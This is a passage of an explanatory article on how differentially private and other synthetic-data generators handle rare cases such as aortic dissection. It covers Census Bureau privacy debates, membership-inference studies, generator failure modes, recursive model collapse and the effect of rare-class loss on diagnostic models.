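Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), a group of Bureau researchers and academics writing in a personal capacity, defend the system in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*. They argue that any method that protects people makes some statistics worse, and that the Bureau consulted users before choosing which statistics to favour. They also point out that the Bureau published the 2020 code, whereas it had kept the details of swapping secret, and many users of the 2010 census did not know the Bureau had altered the data. Some critics had objected that differential privacy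 prevents researchers from computing an essentially unlimited number of statistics. Jarmin and colleagues reply that no method can allow this and still protect anyone.

This is a good reason to have limits, but it does not determine how much of the error should fall on a small racial group. That depended on how the Bureau chose to divide its privacy budget. According to the Census Bureau, the 2026 order against noise applies only to new products, so the 2020 results stay as published.

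### Too many accurate answers

The reply to the critics relies on a mathematical result called the fundamental law of information recovery. Suppose a hospital refuses to say which patients had a dissection, but will say how many did in any group of patients. If it reports one case among Ana and Ben, and two among Ana and Carl, then Ana and Carl both had dissections and Ben did not.

Small errors in the answers don't prevent this. Each approximate count rules out some of the possible lists of cases, and after enough counts every remaining list is nearly the same as the true one. Kulynych and colleagues trace the result to 2003 work by Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim. If the answers are accurate enough, the number of questions an attacker needs grows only in proportion to the number of people in the data. The result applies to synthetic files as well as live query systems, because an attacker can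 compute the same counts from synthetic records.

The number of questions rises quickly with the number of columns. A file with 50 columns has 1,225 pairs, and the table for each pair contains many counts. Kulynych and colleagues warn that guaranteeing accuracy for too many pairwise tables can be enough to expose people. They conclude that no synthetic file can be private and also give valid results for every analysis a researcher might think of. The data holder has to choose a limited set of analyses in advance and design the generator around them. Kulynych and colleagues regard the 2020 census as a model because the Census Bureau specified important uses, such as redistricting, and gave guarantees on both accuracy and privacy.

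Their contrasting example is the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for sharing health records across borders. Its planned uses include epidemiology, drug development and health system planning, and often nobody will know the exact analysis when the data are released. They recommend secure computing environments or controlled access to the real records if researchers need valid results for such broad purposes.

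The law does not imply that rare cases in particular must come out wrong. A hospital network could put the number of dissections on its list and use much of its privacy budget to get that number right. But the list is limited, and a rare condition that nobody thought to include has no guarantee of accuracy.

### What happens inside a private generator

Some generators learn from noisy tables of counts, so the arithmetic above applies to them directly. Neural networks instead learn through many small adjustments. At each step, the training program takes a batch of real records and calculates a gradient for each one, the adjustment that would make the network handle that record better. The usual privacy-protecting version adds two operations.

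1. It clips each gradient, meaning that it shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit.
2. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to the sum.

A record that the network already handles well tends to have a short gradient, which clipping doesn't change. An unusual record often has a long one. If the limit is 1, a typical patient's gradient of 0.5 would pass unchanged, while a dissection patient's gradient of 10 would lose nine-tenths of its length. The noise added next must be large enough to hide any single gradient of the maximum permitted length, so it can easily hide the gradient of the only dissection patient in a batch. Patients with acute coronary syndrome appear in every batch by the hundred, and their gradients mostly point the same way, so they add up to a total that the noise is less likely to hide.

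PATE-GAN, another private generator, splits the real records among several "teacher" networks, which each learn to distinguish real records from fakes. A "student" network learns only from a noisy vote of the teachers, and the generator learns to produce records that the student classifies as real. If the 40 dissections were split at random among 100 teachers, about 67 teachers would have none in their training data. Those teachers would be unlikely to classify a synthetic dissection as real, and they would outvote the rest.

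### Robin Hood and Matthew

Ganev and colleagues tested how these methods affect smaller groups. They compared PATE-GAN with DP-WGAN, which uses clipped gradients, and PrivBayes, which uses noisy tables of counts. Their data included 32,561 adults from a 1994 census extract and 49,983 Texas hospital stays. They varied epsilon from 0.01 to 100 and also tested a version without privacy protection. For each setting, they trained ten generators and drew ten synthetic files from each.

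PrivBayes made small groups larger. It sets negative counts to zero and then rescales the table, which moves records from common categories to rare ones, and the effect grew as epsilon fell. The researchers call this a Robin Hood effect. PATE-GAN usually made small groups smaller, which they call a Matthew effect. When they reduced one sex to less than 10% of the census data, or less than 25% of the hospital data, PATE-GAN generated almost no records for that group at almost every privacy level. DP-WGAN often kept the proportions roughly right when epsilon was above 0.1.

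The researchers trained simple classifiers on the synthetic files to predict income or a long hospital stay, then tested them on real people's records. Accuracy fell more for the less common sex, whether its share of the synthetic data had grown or shrunk. The extra PrivBayes records came from noise, so they gave the classifier no information about real members of that group. For the same reason, a file with 120 synthetic dissections could be worse than one with 40.

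In another test, Ganev and colleagues removed nine-tenths of the eights from a set of handwritten digit images. PATE-GAN then produced no eights, even with the privacy noise turned off, so splitting the data among teachers may have been enough to lose them. When they kept a quarter of the eights instead, a classifier trained on the synthetic images also became noticeably worse at recognising twos, fives and nines. They suggest this happened because those digits look like eights. If that is right, a private generator that reproduces dissection cases badly might also make a classifier somewhat worse at recognising acute coronary syndrome, which can look similar.

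In a more recent experiment, *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of privacy from other causes. They used nearly 490,000 American Community Survey records of Black and White people in five states, with about ten times as many White people as Black. For every pair of attributes, they calculated the share of a group's synthetic records that would have to move to another cell to match the real table. The results below are averages for AIM, the generator that performed best overall. They ran AIM in two ways, training either one model on everyone's records or a separate model for each combination of race and sex.

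| Epsilon | White men, one model | Black men, one model | White men, separate models | Black men, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 8.6% | 2.6% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 8.2% | 1.4% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 2.7% | 11.0% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| No privacy | 3.2% | 12.0% | 1.6% | 3.0% |

With one model, the error for Black men was about three to four times as high as for White men at every privacy setting, and turning privacy off did not help. Most of that gap must therefore have another cause, probably that the model learned relationships that fitted the White majority. The effect of privacy is visible with separate models, where going from no privacy to an epsilon of 1 added one percentage point to the error for White men and five points for Black men.

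The complexity of a group's data mattered as well as its size. In artificial data with two equally large groups, AIM at an epsilon of 1 did worse on the group whose attributes had more complicated relationships, although it performed about equally well on both without privacy protection. This suggests that it may also do poorly on dissection, which has many combinations of symptoms.

Separate models would also be hard to use for a condition this rare. Andrey and colleagues used 1% of their privacy budget to count each group's members, which at an epsilon of 1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 141. Their groups had well over 10,000 people, so the noise hardly mattered. For a group of 40 dissections, the noisy count would fall below zero about one time in three.

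### Finding an outlier in a synthetic file

Given these drawbacks, a data holder might prefer to rely for privacy on synthetic people not being real. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020) tested whether this protects anyone in *Synthetic Data*. Their simulated attacker knows a person's record and tries to learn whether it was in the real data, which could reveal, for example, that the person had been a patient at a certain clinic. The attacker also has 10,000 similar records and knows which type of generator the data holder used.

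1. The attacker trains generators on samples of the similar records, some with the target added and some without, and draws synthetic files from all of them.
2. A classifier learns to tell the two kinds of file apart from summary features such as averages, the frequency of each value and correlations.
3. The attacker applies the classifier to the published synthetic file.

The researchers scored protection from 0, where an attacker does as well with the synthetic file as with the real one, to 1, where the synthetic file gives the attacker no advantage. They used files of 1,000 records from the same two sources as Ganev and colleagues, and tested the attack on five randomly chosen people and five outliers in each. The randomly chosen people scored close to 1. In the hospital data, four of the five outliers scored below 0.8 with all three ordinary generators under one version of the attack,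 and one scored almost 0 with the CTGAN generator, which means the synthetic file protected that patient barely more than the real file would have.

*Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reviews later attacks and also concludes that neither synthetic data nor the generators that produce it should be considered anonymous without additional privacy protection.

Differential privacy with an epsilon of 0.1 should, in theory, give every record a score of at least 0.89, but two of the five hospital outliers scored below 0.1. Stadler and colleagues traced the failure to the software for PrivBayes and PATE-GAN. Both programs read the range of each numerical column and the list of possible categories directly from the real data, without any protection. The patient with the highest hospital bill therefore widened the range of bills in the synthetic data.

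Taking the ranges from other sources restored most of the promised protection but badly damaged the data. Hiding a few extreme bills this way distorted the average across all records. The true average accommodation charge was about $10,000. Even at an epsilon of 10, PrivBayes was off by $621,000 on average with independent ranges, compared with $34,000 when it took the ranges from the real records.

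They also tested whether a protected outlier could still help other patients. A classifier predicted how severe a patient's risk of death was. Including one outlier in the real training data raised the chance of a correct prediction for a similar patient by 19 percentage points. When the classifier was trained on synthetic data from PrivBayes with an epsilon of 1, the benefit fell to 2 points. Some other outliers had made predictions worse when included in the real data, and that effect also disappeared with the synthetic data.

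### One patient or forty

Results like these suggest that a data holder cannot both protect a rare record and reproduce it faithfully. For a single patient's record, this follows from the definition of differential privacy. Suppose the file has only one dissection patient under 20, and 1% of synthetic files would contain a similar patient if she were left out. Including her can raise that figure to at most 1.1% with an epsilon of 0.1, or 2.7% with an epsilon of 1. A generator that reliably reproduced her record would break the guarantee.

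Differential privacy limits a pattern less when many patients share it. Each patient can change the probability of an output by up to a factor of e^ε, so 40 patients together can change it by up to a factor of e^(40ε). At an epsilon of 0.1 this is about 55, so a result that would appear in 1% of files without any of the dissection patients could appear in up to 55% with all of them. At an epsilon of 1 the factor is more than 10^17, which is effectively no limit. Differential privacy therefore allows a generator to learn what dissections have in common, but does not ensure that it will.

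Whether the difference in D-dimer results remains visible depends on epsilon. Suppose the average is 3,000 nanograms per millilitre in the 40 dissection patients and 140 in the others. To limit any one patient's influence, the network lowers all values above 10,000 to 10,000, then adds Laplace noise to the total. With an epsilon of 1 for this one figure, the noise in the dissection patients' average has a standard deviation of about 350, and the difference between the conditions remains obvious. With an epsilon of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 3,500, which is enough to hide the difference. The same would happen if the network divided a total epsilon of 1 equally among ten such figures.

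Privacy protection reduces accuracy less when the generator learns from more patients. In the tests by Stadler and colleagues, a classifier trained on PrivBayes data with an epsilon of 10 was right 62.0% of the time when the generator had learned from 1,000 records, compared with 68.0% for a similar generator without privacy protection. With 5,000 records, the figures were 68.4% and 68.9%. Their outlier experiment added or removed one person at a time, so it supports the either-or claim for single records but provides little evidence about a pattern shared by 40 people. The groups in the other two experiments mostly had hundreds or thousands of members. For groups that large, the privacy guarantee permits much better results than some of the generators achieved, so those losses came partly from the generators' design and a better design could reduce them.

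Some shared patterns do expose individuals. Jarmin and colleagues give the example of a dataset showing that all ten 43-year-old Asian Hispanic men in one postal area have cancer. Anyone who knows one of these men can learn his diagnosis from the data. By contrast, they do not count a finding as a breach of confidentiality if it generalises beyond the people in the data. The finding that a very high D-dimer can point to dissection is of this kind, since it would hold in other hospitals and without any one of the 40 patients. But Susser, Schiff and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Health Data*, warn that general findings can still hurt people, for example if an insurer wrongly decides that someone resembles a high-risk group and charges them more. Differential privacy does not prevent this kind of harm.

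A group of 40 also contains smaller groups, such as the 3% or so with diabetes. That would be a single patient, and a private generator could not reliably show what dissection looked like in that patient. One patient would be weak evidence even in the real file. A network with 4,000 dissections would have about 120 patients with both conditions, and a private generator could reproduce what they had in common despite the noise.

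## How generators drop, blur or invent rare cases

Andrey and colleagues turned privacy protection off and found that privacy noise causes only part of the damage to rare records. Without that noise, what happens to the 40 dissections in the chest-pain file depends on the type of generator and on what people do with its output.

### Trees, regressions and copulas

In tree-based synthesis, the method in the Census Bureau's Washington experiment, separating a group of 40 patients from everyone else is a bigger obstacle than the minimum leaf size of five. Suppose the average D-dimer is again 3,000 in the dissection patients and 140 in the others, with a standard deviation of 1,000 across the file. A split that isolated the dissection patients would reduce the total squared error by only about 0.3%. If the program skips splits that reduce the error by less than 1%, the 40 patients stay in leaves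 with many others, and a synthetic dissection patient will usually get an ordinary D-dimer value. A lower threshold would allow the split, but also many splits that only fit chance patterns.

A regression model with a term for dissection can give these patients the right average D-dimer. But unless its builder adds further terms, it applies to them the relationships estimated from all 100,000 patients. If blood pressure rises with age in the whole file, it will rise at the same rate in the synthetic dissection patients, even if the 40 real ones showed a different pattern.

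Copula synthesis, which Bi and colleagues place between the classical methods and neural networks, has a similar weakness. It models each column separately, then links them. The common Gaussian version uses one correlation per pair of columns, estimated from the whole file, so it can't give the dissection patients different correlations from everyone else.

### Adversarial networks

Suppose the generator in an adversarial network reproduces the chest-pain file perfectly except that it never produces a dissection. If the discriminator (the network trained to tell real records from synthetic ones) sees equal numbers of each, one at a time, its best strategy is to label every dissection real and everything else synthetic. It would be right 50.02% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so adding dissections would barely help the generator fool the discriminator. With batches of 500 real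 records, about four in five would also contain no dissection, so most training steps would provide no information about them.

Bi and colleagues call this failure mode collapse, and warn that small groups can disappear while overall quality scores still look healthy.

In their tutorial *Generating Synthetic Electronic Health Record Data Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train a generative adversarial network on the records of about 181,000 hospital patients. They state that these generators cannot accurately reproduce rare conditions or their correlations with other variables. In their experience, leaving rare conditions in the training data can also make the common ones less accurate. They therefore merged detailed diagnosis codes into broader ones and deleted the 140 diagnoses that fewer than one patient in 20,000 had. Dissection is common enough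 in the chest-pain file to be kept under this rule, but a condition that only eight of the 181,000 patients had would be deleted.

Their method of filling in missing values could also blur a rare condition. Blood pressure was missing for 43.5% of patients, and they replaced each missing reading with one drawn at random from the rest of the file, a method they acknowledge may not be best for every purpose. If readings were missing equally often in the chest-pain file, about 17 of the 40 dissection patients would receive another patient's blood pressure, almost always from someone without a dissection. Any difference in average blood pressure between the two groups would shrink by 43.5% before the generator was trained.

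### Autoencoders and diffusion models

A variational autoencoder rebuilds each record from a short numerical code. The code is slightly random, so each record occupies a small cloud of possible codes. Training reduces the sum of two quantities:

loss = error in the rebuilt record + distance of its cloud from a standard bell curve

The second quantity keeps the clouds close together, so that a randomly drawn code produces a believable record. It also makes clouds overlap, and the decoder (the part that rebuilds records) reduces its error in the overlap by returning an average. Suppose the clouds of the 40 dissection patients coincide with those of 360 patients with acute coronary syndrome, less than 2% of the 20,000 in the file. The decoder would return a D-dimer of about 430 for all 400 patients, which is high for a coronary patient but far too low for a typical dissection patient.

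Gu and colleagues explain that adversarial networks are also limited in the extreme values they can generate, because they usually start from normally distributed random numbers. A normal distribution produces a value more than four standard deviations above its mean only about once in 32,000 draws. To produce very high D-dimer values as often as they occur in real data, the network would have to stretch these few large inputs a great deal.

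Diffusion models learn to remove noise added to real records. To generate a record, they start from pure noise and clean it up over many steps. Gu and colleagues describe their training as stable and free from mode collapse. Bi and colleagues say that diffusion models tend to cover small groups better in experiments, but are not guaranteed to. That caution seems right for a condition with 40 examples. A very noisy record could have come from many different patients, so the network's best estimate is an average of the candidates, weighted by how common they are. Dissections have little weight in that average, and the network has few examples to learn their details from in the later steps.

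### Language models

A language model can generate tabular data after further training on table rows rewritten as sentences. This may help with rare conditions such as dissection, because the model may already have learned about them from other text. But Bi and colleagues warn that it is hard to see how such a model represents subgroups, and that its output can change with the wording of the prompt.

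The settings that control how a language model picks words can remove rare cases even if the model has learned their frequency perfectly. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The temperature setting, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the model is completing the diagnosis in a chest-pain record, with probabilities of 20% for acute coronary syndrome, 0.04% for dissection and 79.96% for all other diagnoses, treated here as one option. Then 100,000 records would contain about 40 dissections at a temperature of 1, but fewer than two at 0.7.

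Another common setting, top-p, keeps options in order of likelihood until their probabilities reach a chosen total, and discards the rest. With a total of 99%, the two common options would be enough, so the model would never output dissection. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, warn that low temperatures and strict cut-offs remove rare outputs. Many users choose such settings because they make the text more consistent and less error-prone.

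The same settings can narrow the descriptions of a condition that does appear. If a user asks for 100 notes about dissection patients, nearly all the notes might describe sudden, tearing chest pain. That description is accurate for many patients, but a model trained on the notes would have few examples of less typical patients to learn from.

### Combinations that match nobody

Generators can also combine values that never occur together. Yan and colleagues trained their network without a penalty for medically impossible records, to show what would happen. It gave male-only diagnoses, such as prostate cancer, to synthetic women more than ten times as often as it gave female-only diagnoses to synthetic men. The researchers suggested that the data for one sex may have been more complex or noisier, but did not investigate the cause.

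They trained the network five times from scratch, and the five versions made these errors at different rates. The version that best matched the real frequencies and measurements ranked fourth at avoiding impossible diagnoses, and the version that matched them worst ranked first. Someone choosing by overall match to the real data would therefore have picked one of the worst versions for these errors.

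In *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues (2025) measured invented records on a larger scale. They treated 12 health datasets as complete populations and trained seven types of generator on samples of 10,000 people. The median share of synthetic records that matched nobody in the population was 99.1%. Yet these records had almost no effect on models trained to predict patients' outcomes. The largest estimated decrease was 0.0002 in the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above one who did not, a standard measure of accuracy.

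The 99.1% figure overstates the problem because it counts both impossible records and believable ones that happen not to exist, and only the impossible ones are clearly errors. Thirty yes-or-no columns allow more than a billion combinations, so even a real patient from another hospital would often match nobody in the original data. However, Pilgram and colleagues' reassuring result comes from a score averaged over all patients, which would hardly change if the invented records caused a model to make wrong predictions for 40 patients.

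### How many dissections a sample contains

Even with a perfect generator, the number of rare cases varies by chance. If each record has a 0.04% chance of being a dissection, the chance that a file of n records has none is (1 − 0.0004)^n, or about e^(−0.0004n). The table compares this chance with the chance for a generator that produces dissections at a quarter of the true rate.

| Records drawn | Expected dissections, true rate | Chance of none | Expected dissections, quarter rate | Chance of none |
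|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 67% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 2% | 1 | 37% |
| 50,000 | 20 | almost zero | 5 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 40 | almost zero | 10 | 0.005% |

A file of 10,000 records from the perfect generator would usually contain some dissections, but the number would vary widely. About 9% of such files would have one or none, and about 5% would have eight or more, at least twice the correct number. A larger file reduces this variation, but it can't correct a generator that has learned the wrong rate. With 100,000 records, the quarter-rate generator would almost certainly produce some dissections, which might reassure a user who checked only that they were present.

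Smaller groups within the condition disappear much sooner. If 3% of dissection patients have diabetes, a perfect sample of 10,000 records would have an 89% chance of including no patient with both conditions.

### What filters remove

Many data holders filter the generated records to remove errors. Discarding the least typical 1% of 100,000 records would hardly change any average, but those 1,000 records could include every dissection.

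Yan and colleagues applied a filter of this kind to the real records before training their generator. They found body mass indexes ranging from 0 to 107,840. They removed 366 patients with values above 60 and another 120 patients with values below 10, calling these values unreasonable for adults. Many of the values were surely typing errors, but a few people with extreme obesity have an index above 60. Applying the same limits to synthetic records would remove such people even if the generator had reproduced them correctly.

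Duplicate filters can also affect rare cases more than common ones. A generator with few examples of a condition may produce many near-copies of the same patients. If 40 synthetic dissection records were near-copies of six patients' records, removing duplicates would leave six. That would accurately reflect the file's lack of variety but make the condition look much rarer than it is.

Some privacy filters remove synthetic records that are too close to one real person's. One method compares the distance to the nearest real record with the distance to the second nearest. Suppose a synthetic coronary patient is at distances of 1.0 and 1.1 from the two nearest real patients. The record passes because it resembles both about equally. An equally accurate synthetic dissection patient might be at distances of 1.0 and 5.0, because real dissection patients are few and vary widely. The filter would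 remove this record as a likely copy. A quality filter that removes records far from any real patient would remove the less accurate dissection records, so the two filters together could leave very few.

Filters also depend on which real records they compare synthetic data against. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) study organisations that can check synthetic data only against their own limited records, and name hospitals as a likely case. Hospitals with 5,000 chest-pain records would have two dissections on average, but about 14% of them would have none. If a hospital with none kept only synthetic records that resembled its own, it could discard accurate dissection records from a shared file.

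### Training on synthetic data again and again

The generators discussed so far learned from real records. But a hospital might fit a new generator to a synthetic file from another hospital, then share the result with a third. Developers create a similar loop when they train new language models on web pages that older models wrote.

Suppose the first perfect generator learns from the real chest-pain file and produces 10,000 records. A second perfect generator learns only from those records and produces another 10,000, and so on. The first synthetic file has four dissections on average. If it happens to have two, the second generator will learn a rate of two in 10,000. If it has none, neither the second generator nor any later one can produce a dissection.

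Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, derived an exact formula for this process, using the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. With an average of four cases in the first file, it is:

chance that none remain after k rounds = e^(−4 × g_k), where g_1 = 1 and each later g is 1 − e^(−previous g)

The middle column of the table shows the results. The last column shows the results with a small flaw added, where each generator produces dissections at 80% of the rate in its training data.

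| Round | Chance that dissections are gone, perfect generators | Chance that dissections are gone, a fifth lost each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% |
| 2 | 8% | 17% |
| 3 | 15% | 32% |
| 4 | 22% | 45% |
| 5 | 29% | 56% |

With perfect generators, the expected number of dissections stays at four in every round. After five rounds, 29% of chains have no dissections, but the rest have 5.6 on average, which keeps the overall average at four. Averaging many chains would give the correct rate, but a hospital with one file would find too many dissections in it, too few or none.

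Larger files slow the loss. Suresh and colleagues found that the time until an item disappears grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original data. With four expected dissections, the chance of losing them all reaches 50% after ten rounds. With 100,000 records per round, and so 40 expected dissections, that takes about 113 rounds. They conclude that fairly common words take a long time to be forgotten, but the same formula implies that an item with only a few examples can disappear quickly.

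### The original model-collapse result

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made this problem widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). In what they call early model collapse, a chain of models loses information about improbable cases, the tails of the data. In late collapse, the output has little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

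They trace the loss to three sources of error. Finite samples can miss rare cases by chance, as in the chest-pain example. A model may also be too simple to represent the data, and the training procedure may favour some patterns over others. All three can build up from one round to the next. They also prove that if each model is a bell curve fitted to a fixed number of samples from the previous one, the variance eventually shrinks to zero.

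They also tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, used it to write a continuation of every passage, and trained a new copy on the result. Over several rounds, the text increasingly consisted of passages to which the first model would have assigned a high probability. But later models also produced some passages that the first model would never have produced. Performance declined only slightly when each round kept a random 10% of the original articles.

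This was a limited test of what happens to rare knowledge, because Shumailov and colleagues measured how well the models predicted ordinary Wikipedia text and did not check whether particular rare facts survived. They also generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so that choice, rather than retraining, may have caused some of the narrowing.

### Keeping the real records

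Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that most such experiments threw away the old data after every round. They compared replacing the data with accumulating it, where each round adds synthetic data to a pool that still contains the original data. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose from round to round when new data replaced the old, but stayed the same or fell when the data accumulated.

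The amount of data did not explain the whole difference. In one check, the replacement models trained on a dataset that grew to match the accumulated one but was entirely synthetic. Their performance still got worse, although more slowly.

A simple regression model shows why accumulation helps. If each dataset replaces the last, every refit adds the same amount of error, and after n rounds the total is n times the error of the first fit. If the data accumulate, the newest dataset is only 1/n of the pool in round n. It moves the estimate by only 1/n as much, and so adds 1/n² as much squared error. The total can't exceed

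1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64

times the error of the first fit, however many rounds follow. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extended the argument to other types of model.

The same calculation applies to the dissections. Suppose the pool starts with 10,000 real records, including four dissections, and each round adds 10,000 records from a perfect generator fitted to the whole pool. The four real cases always remain in the pool. The expected rate stays at four per 10,000, and the rate's standard deviation never exceeds 1.6 per 10,000.

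Accumulation is less effective against a generator that consistently underproduces rare cases. If it generates dissections at 80% of the rate in its training data, the rate in the pool falls to 74% of the true rate after five rounds and 43% after 100. This decline is much slower than under replacement, which would leave 33% after five rounds, but it continues with every round.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. When they added each generation's synthetic faces to the training data instead of replacing it, the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include less common details such as glasses and accessories. The error also kept rising, although much more slowly than with replacement.

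It also requires access to the original data. A developer of language models can keep its old web pages, but a researcher usually receives a synthetic hospital file because the real records are confidential, and so has no real dissections to add to the pool.

### Where the debate stands in 2026

Researchers disagree partly about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same result as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

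Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation paper, and these colleagues argue that average performance is unlikely to decline catastrophically if developers keep real data and continue to improve its quality. But they conclude that "real tail data and modes will be lost", and that nobody knows how much or how quickly. Rare cases can disappear long before such a decline. In the chest-pain example, with replacement and 10,000 records per round, it would take roughly 10,000 rounds for every record to have the same diagnosis, but only ten for an even chance of losing all dissections.

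*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that, in regression models, mixing synthetic data with real data remains harmful unless the synthetic share becomes negligible. This does not directly contradict the finding by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that error need not grow without limit when data accumulates, because the comparison here holds the total amount of data fixed, so every synthetic record replaces a real one. A mixture can also remain worse than purely real data even if its error stops growing.

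*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats each round of training as a random step away from the truth, with smaller steps for larger samples. It proves that, without real data, the sample must grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds to prevent collapse, and faster still if the models are biased. This agrees with the check by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in which a fully synthetic dataset grew only linearly and performance still declined.

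By 2026, researchers had largely stopped treating collapse as an automatic result of reusing synthetic data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that stability depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data that remains and how the sample size changes. Xie and Hu recommend using real data in every round, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the standard remedy. Researchers have not settled how much synthetic data is safe, and Xie and Hu say the limit depends on the task.

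Two papers from 2026 show that generators can still lose rare cases when real data remain in use. Qiao and colleagues proved that accumulation can fail if someone filters each round's output for closeness to a narrow target. In their simplified model, the average moves to the target and variety shrinks toward zero, quickly at first and then more slowly. The original data stay in the pool but make up a shrinking share of it. The proof assumes bell-shaped data and a filter with a single ideal record, so it does not give a rate of loss for hospital files, but it suggests that a filter meant to protect quality can undo the benefit of keeping real data.

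In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) mixed new real data with synthetic data in every round and tracked both the size of a rare group and its most typical members. One test used small pictures of clothing, with bags as the rare group. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Zhang and colleagues had added random noise to some of the synthetic data between rounds. The noise kept the total up by moving other items across the loose boundary of the bag category, but it also moved real-looking bags away from the category's centre.

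They used only 128 training examples per round in their main experiments and added the noise on purpose, so the 57% figure is not a forecast for hospital data. But a similar exchange could happen in the chest-pain file. The clearest dissections could disappear while blurred coronary patients were labeled as dissections, which could leave the count at 40.

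## What a model does when its training data lack the rare case

A diagnostic model would be worse if its synthetic chest-pain training data contained ten aortic dissections instead of 40, or if they contained 40 that looked like acute coronary syndrome. Someone who knows the true rate can largely correct for the wrong number of dissections, but a model that learned the wrong features of the disease needs better data.

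### Wrong frequency and wrong features

A probability estimate depends on how common a diagnosis is and on how well the patient's findings fit it. Bayes' rule combines them using odds (the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not):

odds of dissection given the findings = overall odds of dissection × (frequency of the findings in dissection patients ÷ their frequency in everyone else)

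Suppose a patient's findings are 25 times as common in dissection patients as in the others. With 40 dissections in 100,000 records, the overall odds of dissection are about 0.0004, so this patient's odds are 0.01, a probability of about 1%. If the hospitals scan everyone above 0.5%, this patient gets a scan. A model trained on a file with ten dissections in 100,000 records would estimate 0.25%, and the patient would not get one.

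That model still ranks patients in the right order, because the lower frequency divides everyone's odds of dissection by four. The user can correct for this by multiplying the odds by four, lowering the threshold for a scan, or counting each dissection four times during training. All of these corrections require the true rate, and none replaces the lost examples. An average estimated from ten patients is about twice as uncertain as one from 40, and if the file has no dissections, there are no examples to reweight.

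Reweighting synthetic records can't correct features that were generated wrongly. Suppose 80% of real dissection patients have a D-dimer above some limit, compared with 4% of other patients. The odds of dissection are then 96 times as high for someone above the limit as for someone below it. If only 20% of the synthetic dissection patients are above the limit, the ratio falls to six. Counting each dissection record a hundred times would raise the odds equally for both people, so the ratio would still be six. A model that combines several findings would therefore give D-dimer too little weight compared with, say, age, and could rate a coronary patient as more likely to have a dissection than someone who has one.

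### How little the accuracy score moves

Suppose a model trained on the real file detects 32 of the 40 dissections (a sensitivity of 80%), and a model trained on a synthetic file detects eight (20%). The second model misses 24 more patients, but if nothing else changes, its accuracy over 100,000 records is only 0.024 percentage points lower.

The table adds 2,000 false alarms for each model and a penalty for each kind of mistake. The penalty is 1 for a false alarm, which leads to an unnecessary scan, and 200 for a missed dissection. This ratio roughly matches the 0.5% threshold for a scan. These numbers are invented.

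| Model | Missed dissections | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 80% | 8 | 2,000 | 97.992% | 3,600 |
| Detects 20% | 32 | 2,000 | 97.968% | 8,400 |
| Never suspects dissection | 40 | 0 | 99.960% | 8,000 |

The model that never flags dissection is the most accurate, but the model that detects 80% of dissections costs less than half as much. At these prices, the model that detects 20% is worse than no model. It is worth using only if a missed dissection costs more than 250 times as much as a false alarm. For the model that detects 80%, the threshold is 62.5 times.

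A model that had seen few dissections would probably miss more of them but also raise fewer false alarms, so its accuracy could rise while its sensitivity fell. Scoring dissection patients separately would reveal the drop in sensitivity.

### Why a single example can matter

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all records, so it might seem harmless for a model to ignore a few odd ones. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that this is costly when the data have a long tail, meaning many kinds of record that are each rare but together make up a substantial share. He defines how far an algorithm memorises a record's label as

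chance of predicting the label correctly after training on all the data − the same chance after training without that record

A large difference means that the algorithm could not have worked out the label from the other records.

In Feldman's model, each class is a mixture of subpopulations whose frequencies nobody knows in advance. Many subpopulations appear exactly once in a dataset of n records. Some have a true frequency of around one in n, so similar cases are likely to turn up again and learning from the single example will help. Others are so rare that the example will probably never be useful. The algorithm can't tell the two kinds apart from one example, so it has to memorise both to get close to the best possible accuracy. For the same reason, it may also have to memorise some wrong labels.

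Feldman calculates how much error an algorithm adds by not fitting rare records, using a standard long-tailed distribution in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 records, about 17% of the records are the only one of their kind. An algorithm that fails to fit them gets an additional 7% or so of new cases wrong compared with the best possible algorithm, whose error rate is about 15% if there are ten equally common classes.

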